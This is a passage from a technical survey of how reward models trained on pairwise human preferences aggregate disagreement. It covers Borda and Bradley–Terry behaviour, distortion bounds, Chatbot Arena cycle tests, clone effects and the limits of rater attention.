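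The score can also go against both the majority and the average, so majority rule does not fully explain this result. In another example from the same paper, raters value each response numerically. Response A gets a 10 from 60% of raters and a 0 from the rest. Response B gets a 3 from 90% of raters, including everyone who likes A, and a 1 from the others. Response C gets a 2 from everyone.

| Response | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Borda score |
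|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others by a majority, but B has the highest Borda score because it beats C so often. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives B a score 0.15 above A's. The fitted model therefore predicts that raters will prefer B to A 54% of the time, but 60% of raters prefer A.

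Developers who train on each pair's majority label (a hard label) instead of its vote shares (a soft label) apply a different voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. Under that rule, A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked in a simulation that trained scores depart from average utility in this way. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth a to everyone, while the rest were worth 2a to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so their average utility was also a. The learned scores followed the Borda scores closely. An option at 0.9, which divides the raters, has a Borda score of 50%, the same as an option worth 0.4 to everyone.

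The scores rank responses by average utility if a rater's utility for each response is the response's average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, subject to a mild condition on that distribution. If A then has a higher average than B, it beats any third response at least as often as B does, and the mild condition ensures that it beats B more than half the time, so its Borda score is higher. These assumptions cover many kinds of noisy judgment, including Thurstone's model with equal spreads. They exclude the admissions assistant, where the deviations for the response with the grant are +16.8 for a fifth of customers and −4.2 for the rest, while those for the other response can all be zero. They also exclude raters with lasting tastes, because someone who dislikes long answers will mark down several responses at once.

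Without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons. Two responses, A and B, are enough to show this. In one pool, half the raters value B at 3 more than A and half value it at 1 less, so B is better by 1 on average. In another, half value B at 1 more and half at 3 less, so B is worse by 1 on average. If all raters pick the response they value more, half of each pool picks A and half picks B. Any method that receives only the comparisons must give the same answer for both pools, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

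Randomness in individual raters' choices reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose each customer of the admissions company follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, and the utility gap in favour of the grant response is +5 for low-income students and −1 for the others. The average gap is +0.2. But 99.3% of the first group's labels and 26.9% of the second group's favour that response, so it wins 41% of labels overall and the fitted gap is −0.35. The logistic curve is almost flat at 5, so the extra strength of the low-income students' preference adds few labels. Halpern and colleagues note that the order of average utility can't in general be recovered for any nonlinear curve of this kind.

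### How far the outcome can fall below the best average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce users' average utility. They assume that every user's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers A to B with probability σ(η(u_A − u_B)), where η is the same for all users and measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. They also assume that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from one distribution, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the best achievable average utility.

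They first leave out the KL penalty, so that training puts all of the policy's probability on the response with the highest Borda score. Define

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η).

D is the logistic curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and η. It grows with η because the curve flattens away from zero. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. The Borda rule's distortion is greater than D and at most D². For large η, the Borda rule's distortion is at least about η, which is about twice D.

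| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Least distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for Borda (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantee is worse when users are more reliable, because users who always choose the response they value more reveal only the order of their preferences, not the strength. When users choose somewhat at random, they choose a response more consistently the more strongly they prefer it. Near the middle of the logistic curve, the chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so averaging choices is nearly the same as averaging utilities.

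The lower limit comes from a population whose labels contain no information. Suppose that η = 4.60 and that 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly offset the many weak ones, so raters split evenly on every pair. The special response has an average utility of 0.023, against 0.0098 for the others, but the comparisons don't show which one it is. This is an extreme case, in which almost nobody gets much from any response, and the table is not a forecast for ordinary data.

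Limiting how far the policy may move from its starting model can make the distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons accurately at the expense of the comparison between two other responses. Those two are the only responses the policy can realistically choose between, and it chooses the wrong one. In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with η, and it has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. The exponential result relies on comparisons whose mix of responses differs greatly from what the starting model writes, and the researchers leave open what happens when the two match.

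Nash learning from human feedback does better by this measure. It trains a policy whose responses win at least half of their direct comparisons against those of any other policy, without using scores. Its distortion is exactly D, with or without a limit on how far the policy can move, so it achieves the best possible guarantee when each user makes one comparison. More information per user could improve on this. Halpern and colleagues cite results that, under mild conditions on the raters' preferences, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, whereas one is not.

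### Giving each response a distribution of scores

Developers who want to keep reward models can try to represent the disagreement instead of averaging it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of possible scores. One version outputs a mean and a spread, like the two-output model that Fang and colleagues later studied. Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

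The researchers compute an explained variance from either version. This is the variance of the mean scores across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. It is close to 1 if the text accounts for nearly all the differences in score, and it doesn't depend on the unit of the model's scores and spreads.

| Training labels | Mean and spread | Ten values |
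|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, the pooled data have the lowest explained variance, so the method detected the conflict without information about which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness. But a single value is hard to interpret, because 0.53 comes from two conflicting criteria in one column and from a single criterion in the other. Ordinary noise in raters' judgments also lowers explained variance. The measure is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same kind of model, but not for deciding whether a particular dataset has hidden context.

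Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributions to choose between responses, ranking each by the score it had only a 1% chance of falling below. Suppose a safe response has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an unsafe one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 because the two criteria disagree about it. Their 1% scores are −1.16 and −2.99, so the safe response ranks higher despite its lower mean.

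With the ten-value model, the cautious rule favoured the unsafe response on 13.4% of the test prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary pooled model. Its helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 68.2%. The safety improvement came from the rule, since both distributional models favoured the unsafe response more often than the ordinary model when responses were ranked by their mean scores, on 32.1% of prompts for the ten-value model and 30.5% for the other. The cautious rule lowered the other model's rate only to 20.3%. All of these rates are well above the 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels alone.

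This kind of caution also penalises responses that should win. If the admissions assistant's grant response is worth 20 to low-income students and −1 to everyone else, and omitting the grant is worth 0 to everyone, a cautious rule omits it. If omitting the grant were instead worth −20 to low-income students and mentioning it were worth 0 to them, raters would make the same choices, but the cautious rule would mention the grant. Comparisons can't distinguish these cases because they don't fix a zero point for each rater, so whether caution protects the minority depends on how the model happens to divide the variation among raters between the two responses.

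### Sets of reward models that reproduce the split

Another remedy replaces the single reward model with several that disagree in the same proportions as the raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. No single set of scores fits the earlier example of two camps with opposite rankings, but two reward models, one for each ranking, weighted ¾ and ¼, match the raters' split on every pair exactly.

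They prove that a number of models proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the average squared error below ε, regardless of the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known preference shares. They therefore add models one at a time and train each on the errors left by the earlier ones.

The researchers tested this on four datasets with several raters per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model could achieve if its output were reduced to a vote for one response. Such a vote has an error of at least 0.09 on a pair that splits raters 70 to 30. This is a weak baseline, because a Bradley–Terry reward model also produces a score gap, and a gap of 0.85 would predict the 70% preference without error. The experiment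 shows that the sets capture some of the disagreement between raters, but not that they predict it better than one well-calibrated reward model does.

A calibrated set may not reveal the actual groups of raters. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the raters' favourite in the second. So a set can match the split on every pair and still misrepresent which response people like best, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge.

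Reproducing the disagreement faithfully may also be the wrong goal. In the HH-RLHF experiment, a calibrated set might contain one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, weighted equally. Choosing at random between Siththaranjan and colleagues' two single-criterion models would favour the unsafe response 28% of the time, slightly more often than the pooled model did. The researchers write that calibration may not suit highly contested or sensitive questions. The method makes more sense for matters of taste, where an assistant could offer several answers or let users pick the model that suits them.

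### The case for Borda

Despite these problems, Borda is a reasonable way to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority ranks A first, but 45% rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. The Borda scores are 55% for A and 72.5% for B. A developer who has to give all users the same assistant could well prefer B. The usual objection, according to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, is that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

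Ignoring strength of preference also has advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile across raters' individual rankings of all the responses. Every rater therefore has equal influence, however strong their feelings. That hurts the low-income students in the admissions example, but it also limits the influence of people with extreme views, and they warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

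Borda also suits the pairwise comparisons that developers collect. Many voting rules give each response points for its place in every rater's ranking, for instance one point for each first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only rule of this type whose result depends only on the share of raters who prefer each response in each pair. Counting first places would need more information, as shown by the two populations above that split evenly on every pair.

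One weakness of the rule that matters for reward models is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater who likes A best and B second can help A by claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average.

The ranking also depends on which other responses the developers sampled. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 75% prefer B to C. A leads with a Borda score of 60% to B's 57.5%. If the developers add a paraphrase of C that raters judge exactly as they judge C, A stays at 60% but B rises to 63% and overtakes it, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. This could easily happen, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. The survey describes a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, which requires the developer to decide how to measure closeness.

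The Borda count is easier to defend as a compromise between people with different tastes than as one between helpfulness and harmlessness. If a developer pools these labels, the number of labels of each kind and the sizes of the majorities determine how much harm a helpful answer may do. If the records show whether each rater judged helpfulness or harmlessness, the developer can instead train two reward models and choose the trade-off directly, as Wang and colleagues did when they added their transformed rewards.

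## Chatbot Arena votes that no single score can reproduce

Even when all its raters answer the same question, a reward model cannot reproduce their preferences if the log-odds are not additive. Checking for additivity requires many votes on each of many overlapping pairs. Reward model datasets rarely include these, but the public Chatbot Arena data does.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the exact condition. Scores that reproduce every preference probability exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. It is easy to see that scores imply zero sums, because around the loop from A to B to C and back to A the gaps are

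(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

For the converse, we can set one item's score to zero and get every other item's score by adding the log-odds along a chain of comparisons linking it to the first. If two chains gave an item different scores, going out along one and back along the other would form a loop with a nonzero sum.

A loop can break this condition even if the majorities are not circular. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. The majorities rank the responses A, B, C, but the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A are 0.41, 1.99 and −0.41, which sum to 1.99. Under the model, the rates for A over B and B over C imply that A beats C 92% of the time.

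### The test on 15,001 votes

Xing used a public set of 57,477 Arena contests between 64 chatbots, including Claude 2.1 and early versions of GPT-4. He dropped the ties (31% of the contests), kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest group of chatbots linked by these pairs. This left 32 chatbots, 74 of the 496 possible pairs, and 15,001 votes. The 32 scores have 31 independent gaps to match 74 log-odds, so the data contain 43 independent loops on which the condition could fail.

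He then split the log-odds into the best least-squares fit that any set of scores can achieve, with each pair weighted by its votes, and a remainder called the cyclic part. The weighted squares of the two parts add up to those of the original log-odds, so the cyclic part can be measured as a share of the total variation, which was 4.2% in the Arena votes.

Chance produces some cyclic variation in votes even if true scores exist. To find out how much, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it, with the same number of votes per pair as in the real data. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely reached the 4.2% found in the real data (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result (p = 0.007). It is therefore unlikely that a single set of scores generated these win rates.

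The misfit is small, however. Predicting the votes from the best scores instead of the observed win rates raises the loss by 0.0034 bits per comparison. (A bit is the unit of loss for logarithms to base 2, and equals 0.69 in the units used so far.) Part of this increase is sampling noise, and Xing roughly estimates the rest at 0.0013 bits. For a pair that splits voters about evenly, that is like predicting a win rate of around 52% when the true rate is 50%. The sampling error on a single pair with about 200 votes is larger, at 3.5 percentage points, which helps explain why no individual loop stood out and the evidence lies in the total.

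The result also depends on how ties are treated. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both chatbots, the p-value rose to 0.06, and when he also included sparsely compared pairs, the excess was no longer significant. He attributes this to uninformative votes pulling every log-odds towards zero. That is plausible, but nearly a third of the contests ended in a tie, and the results of a test that discards them apply only to voters who had a preference. Without ties, the excess remained when he changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008).

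Pooling could also explain the cyclic part. Suppose three raters rank three items A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but together they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a pool with these rates to show that consistent people can produce preferences that no Bradley–Terry model fits. The log-odds sum to 2.08 around the loop, and the loss is lowest when all three items have the same score. Different kinds of prompt would have the same effect. If chatbot A gives the best answers to coding questions, B to requests for poems and C to medical questions, their win rates can form a cycle even though the answers to each prompt can be ranked consistently. Xing's explanation is that voters pay closer attention to some differences than to others, but he acknowledges that the Arena votes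 are not enough to distinguish this from pooling.

These scores are for chatbots, while a reward model scores individual responses. The cycle condition still applies, because it holds for any set of items. The 4.2% figure doesn't, because a chatbot's win rate averages over thousands of prompts and a comparison of two responses involves only one. A prompt with a single labelled pair has no loops, but loops can form across prompts if the network represents similar responses in similar ways. For example, if it distinguishes concise, detailed and friendly answers, comparisons between these types on different prompts can form a loop, just as contests between chatbots can. The size of the cyclic part among responses is unknown.

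### What the loss returns when no scores fit

Training still produces scores if the condition fails. To see which, take a pair where raters prefer A with probability p and the model predicts q. The average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the loss of a perfect prediction, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

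is the extra cost of predicting q. Training can't change H(p). Summed over the data, it therefore minimises

Σ n_ij KL(p_ij ‖ σ(r_i − r_j)),

where n_ij is the number of times raters compared i with j. This is the weighted divergence that Pukdee and colleagues derive, so training returns the nearest Bradley–Terry probabilities by that measure.

The test used synthetic data with 16 items and known scores between −1 and 1. One set of comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A second set used altered preference probabilities that no scores could reproduce, though the original scores were still the closest fit. Small neural networks were then trained on both sets.

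| Comparisons | Score error, exact data | Score error, altered data | Probability error, exact data | Probability error, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

With more data, the networks approached the target scores equally well on both the exact and the altered data. But at the largest sample, their predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered data, compared with 2.8 points on the exact data. The error on the altered data was still falling slowly, but it cannot reach zero. Getting almost the same scores each time the model is retrained on fresh samples would show that the nearest fit is well determined, but not that the scores are right.

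The best-fitting scores can also rank responses in an order that contradicts the majority votes. With equal numbers of comparisons, the three responses from the earlier example get scores of 1.10 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | Raters' preference | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

B ranks first although A beats both B and C. When every pair is compared equally often, the scores follow the Borda ranking, which orders responses by average win rate. B averages 64% and A averages 60%, because B beats C 88% of the time. Every predicted win rate is wrong by 13 points. A pool of perfectly consistent raters could produce these preferences if 60% of them rank the responses A, B, C, 28% rank them B, C, A, and 12% rank them C, B, A.

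### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Because each pair counts in proportion to its frequency, developers can change the ranking by changing which pairs they collect. Suppose raters compare A with B w times as often as each other pair. When log-odds are small, σ(d) is close to ½ + d/4, and Xing shows that the fit is then approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds. Set C's score to 0, write x and y for the scores of A and B, and round the log-odds to 0.4, 0.4 and 2. The fit minimises

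w(x − y − 0.4)² + (x − 0.4)² + (y − 2)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives

w(x − y − 0.4) + (x − 0.4) = 0,
−w(x − y − 0.4) + (y − 2) = 0.

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one and solving for the gap gives

x − y = 0.8(w − 2) / (1 + 2w).

With equal counts (w = 1), B leads by 0.27. At w = 2 the two scores are equal, and at w = 4 A leads by 0.18. In this approximation, A ranks first once raters compare A with B more than twice as often as each other pair, even if no rater's preferences change. The approximation is imprecise here because the log-odds of an 88% preference is not small. With the exact loss, A overtakes B at w = 1.4.

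Near-duplicate responses can also change the ranking, as the earlier Borda example showed. Here, adding a paraphrase of B puts A first. A's average win rate stays at 60%, while B's drops to (40% + 50% + 88%)/3, or 59.3%, because B splits evenly with its paraphrase. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that under the standard fit, adding a response can change the scores by more than some fixed amount, however similar it is to an existing one.

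They illustrated this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A network trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions of romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-duplicates, a network trained in the same way scored descriptions of art highest.

Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, measuring distance between numerical representations of the text. For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) reduces the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42. Multiplying each pair's loss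 by the weights of its two responses kept the scores for all three Paris topics almost unchanged. Procaccia and colleagues say they built the case to show the problem, and that it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair.

The result of direct preference optimization (DPO) also depends on how often each pair of responses is compared, even when the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace this to the limited set of policies that a language model can represent. In their example, three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable number, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the responses scoring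 1 and 0, training makes the first response more likely and the best one less likely, and the average reward drops below that of the starting model. In the small-log-odds approximation, equal counts would move the policy in the right direction.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence for leaderboards by first estimating the preference probability for every pair and then fitting scores to the log-odds with equal weights. The number of votes on a pair then affects the precision of the scores, but not what they estimate. Equal weighting doesn't determine which summary is best, however. The paper also describes rank centrality, in which a hypothetical person switches repeatedly from one item to another in proportion to how often raters prefer the alternative, and each item's score is the share of time spent on it. In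 the running example those shares are 39% for A, 35% for B and 26% for C, so A ranks first, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit to the same data puts B first.

### Violated voting axioms

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judged the Bradley–Terry fit by two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking without contradictions, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the scores follow it. The scores in the example above violate majority consistency because they put B first, while the majorities rank A over B over C.

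The proof by Ge and colleagues about weighted sums of fixed features, mentioned earlier, covers both requirements. It holds even when all pairs have equal counts, and for a wide class of convex losses that includes the pairwise logistic loss. A small example adapted from theirs shows how the fitted score can contradict a unanimous preference. Responses A, B and C have (detail, accuracy) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A fourth response, C′, has very slightly less detail than C and is more accurate by the same amount. Three quarters of raters give detail a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2, while the rest use weights of −1 and 0.5. All of the raters prefer C′ to C.

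If raters compare all six pairs equally often, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives detail a weight of about 0.58 and accuracy about 0.24. It therefore scores C′ below C, although every rater prefers C′. The pair C and C′ has almost no influence on the weights because its score gap is close to zero, whichever of the two scores higher. The weights come from the large differences between the other responses, on which the raters disagree. The model could also have produced the majority ranking, A, B, C′, C, since the larger group of raters ranks the responses that way.

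Training on majority labels restores majority consistency in this setting, but Ge and colleagues show that no linear rule based only on majorities can guarantee Pareto optimality. They construct a more complex rule that satisfies both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses linear programming to find scores that satisfy both, with a constraint for each unanimous pair. Both methods need to know how raters split on each pair. If each pair has only one label, every preference in the data looks unanimous, including the mistaken ones.

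It is unclear how much these failures matter for large reward models. The score is usually a weighted sum of the network's last internal features, but training normally adjusts those features too. A network that could give every response its own score would satisfy Pareto optimality. The theorem applies more directly when developers freeze the language model and train only the final layer. Pukdee and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training one reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four models on comparisons from UltraFeedback.

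| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |

Connectivity measures how well the training pairs would reveal the differences between reward models that matter on the test responses. The two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity and lower accuracy, which fits the view that the choice of pairs matters. But accuracy doesn't consistently rise with connectivity across the table, and the datasets also differ in their topics and raters, so four results can't isolate the effect of the choice of pairs.

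### Preference models without a single score

One response is to drop the single score, as Munos and colleagues did in 2023 with Nash learning from human feedback. Their method starts from a preference model that takes both responses as input together and predicts the probability that a rater prefers one of them. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the preference model's output for a pair is the difference between two separate scores. Without that restriction, a preference model can fit 60%, 60% and 88% exactly.

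*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more structured version that represents each response as a vector instead of a number. In the simplest case, the vectors are points on a circle, and the log-odds of A over B are proportional to the sine of the angle from B to A. Three points 120 degrees apart then form a cycle. With a scale factor of 0.80, each beats the next two thirds of the time, as in the pool of three raters. More dimensions allow more complicated patterns.

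Papers in this line of work usually argue that human preferences contain cycles that scores can't represent. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), which extends the two-player game to many players, gives this as a reason to abandon Bradley–Terry rewards. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in people's choices. The Arena test supports the claim that cyclic variation exists but gives little reason to think it is large. The cyclic part is 4.2% of the variation in the Arena votes before any correction for noise, compared with 31% in the 60/60/88 example. Predicting an average Arena vote from the best scores loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison, compared with 0.06 in the example.

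An average can still hide large errors on a few pairs, and policy training can magnify small ones, as Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey. Near an even split, an error of two percentage points corresponds to an error of 0.08 in the difference between the two rewards. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, this changes the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of 2.2, and with a strength of 0.01, by a factor of about 3,000. However, a general preference model also makes errors, and it can fit noise more easily when each pair has only one label. It is also less convenient for ranking, since eight candidate responses need only eight scores from a reward model but up to 28 pairwise judgments from a preference model.

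The better argument for these models concerns how to use the predicted preferences. In the running example, A beats both alternatives, so a policy trained without a KL penalty to win direct comparisons would always write A, while a policy trained on the Bradley–Terry scores would favour B. If the preferences form a cycle, no response beats all the others, and *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the equilibrium policy then has to mix several responses. In the pool of three raters, it would write each response a third of the time, and no other policy could consistently beat this mixture, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes.

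Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developers want. They can get the Borda compromise from either kind of model. But if they want the response that wins its direct comparisons, and the raters' preferences are as far from additive as in this example, a Bradley–Terry reward model can rank the wrong response first no matter how many labels they collect.

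## A perception experiment with response times

A set of scores can reproduce every preference probability and still misstate how much better one response is than another. Checking the score gaps requires an objective measure of the real difference in quality, which nobody has for chatbot answers. Perception experiments do have an objective measure of the difference between the options, so Xing reanalysed one that Tavares, Perona and Rangel published in 2017.

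Participants saw two rotated bars and picked the one whose angle was closer to a target. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference between the bars, which ran from −3 to 3 in steps of 1. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices. Because participants judged angles rather than texts or matters of taste, the experiment can show how comparisons behave as measurements, but not how well people rate responses.

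Across all participants, the log-odds of picking a bar rose by 1.14 for each step in its favour. For individuals, the increase ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold difference in sensitivity. With a one-step difference, the least sensitive person would pick the better bar 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. Suppose the least sensitive person labelled only pairs that differ by three steps, and the most sensitive only pairs that differ by one. The fitted score gaps would be 1.35 and 2.70, so the smaller difference would get the larger gap. Rescaling every score can correct a uniform change in sensitivity, but it can't correct this reversed order.

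Xing also found that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The second figure is near zero by design. Each bar was the better one about equally often at every size of difference, so knowing which bar someone picked doesn't help predict the size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Identifying which of the four possible sizes was shown would take up to 2 bits, and one response time provides roughly 2% of that. Response times are therefore useful mainly as averages over many choices.

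Many repeated choices between the same two bars would give the log-odds, but these still combine the size of the difference with the person's sensitivity to it.

### Quality, attention and leaning

Xing describes each comparison of two responses, A and B, by

log-odds of A over B = b + a × q.

Here q is how much better A is by the standard the developers intend, as judged by someone who has taken in everything relevant. The attention a, which is never negative, is how strongly that difference affects raters' choices on this pair. The leaning b is any pull towards A that comes from something other than quality, such as its format or its place on the screen. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people take in less information when it requires more effort. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula but doesn't claim to derive it in full.

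The bar experiment shows what looks like a leaning. For a given difference in angle, each extra second people spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of picking it, almost as much as for a whole step of quality. However, people may look longer at a bar because they have already begun to favour it.

Choices can't separate the three quantities. If raters prefer A 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.10, and each row of this table is equally consistent with that value.

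| Leaning towards A (b) | Attention (a) | True advantage of A (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 1.10 | 0 | any value |
| 2.00 | 0.3 | −3 |

In the last row, B is the much better response. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general, since for any true qualities and any levels of attention, some set of leanings reproduces all the preference probabilities. Even if we assume there are no leanings, the choices determine only which response in each pair is better, not by how much, because differences in attention can account for a gap of any size. With more labels, we could estimate the log-odds more precisely, but we still couldn't separate them into quality, attention and leanings. A larger network trained on the same labels has the same problem.

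An even split is ambiguous in the same way. Two programs may be equally good, or one may contain a security flaw that no rater has spotted. In the second case, attention is zero however serious the flaw is, and if there is no leaning, the log-odds are zero too. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives a gap of zero in both cases. Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety, where a hidden difference is most plausible.

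This also affects which pairs are worth labelling. As attention falls, the information that a label carries about quality falls with the square of attention. A developer who collects more labels on evenly split pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model treats those labels as the most informative about the gap, may therefore learn little about quality. Suppose the qualities differ by 1 and we want to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 labels if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough. Pointing out the relevant lines of code to raters would then help more than hiring more raters.

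### Small differences that everyone notices

A large gap can also come from a trivial difference. If one response is a copy of another with one typo fixed, and 99% of raters prefer the corrected copy, the gap is 4.60. If another response gives much better advice than its rival, but on a contested question, so that only 60% of raters prefer it, the gap is 0.41, about one eleventh as large. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1 would multiply the corrected copy's odds against the original by 99, and the better advice's odds against its rival by only 1.5.

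To read gaps as amounts of quality, we have to assume that differences people notice equally often are equally large. This assumption goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 measured sensation in just noticeable differences and treated them all as equal. In 1927 Thurstone extended the approach to qualities with no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes. His general model lets the errors of perception vary from pair to pair, which gives it more unknowns than the comparisons can determine. People usually fit a simplified version that assumes the errors are equally large for every pair, and the Bradley–Terry model makes the corresponding assumption.

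Two well-known objections concern options that resemble each other. Gérard Debreu raised one in 1960 when he reviewed Luce's book on choice. Suppose a listener has no preference between two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, and picks a Debussy recording over either one 60% of the time. Luce's axiom implies that the listener picks the Debussy only 43% of the time when all three are on offer. But adding a second recording of the same symphony should hardly change how often the listener picks the Debussy.

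Debreu's example needs a choice among three options, which preference data for reward models rarely contain. In 1972, Amos Tversky discussed an example that applies to pairs. Someone who can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome will certainly prefer the Paris trip plus a dollar to the Paris trip alone, but the extra dollar won't settle the choice between Paris and Rome.

The typo has the same effect as the dollar. Let A and B be two very different answers between which raters split evenly, and let A′ be A with its typo fixed. If 99% prefer A′ to A, additive log-odds imply that 99% also prefer A′ to B. But raters would probably still split about evenly between A′ and B, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. If raters compare the pairs equally often, the fitted scores predict that A′ beats A 81% of the time, A′ beats B 68% of the time, and B beats A 68% of the time. Including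 the comparison between A and A′ therefore puts A well below B and A′ well above it, even though raters split about evenly between B and either version. Two sampled responses seldom differ by a single typo, but raters will generally find it easier to compare similar answers than different ones.

### Tastes that fit the model perfectly

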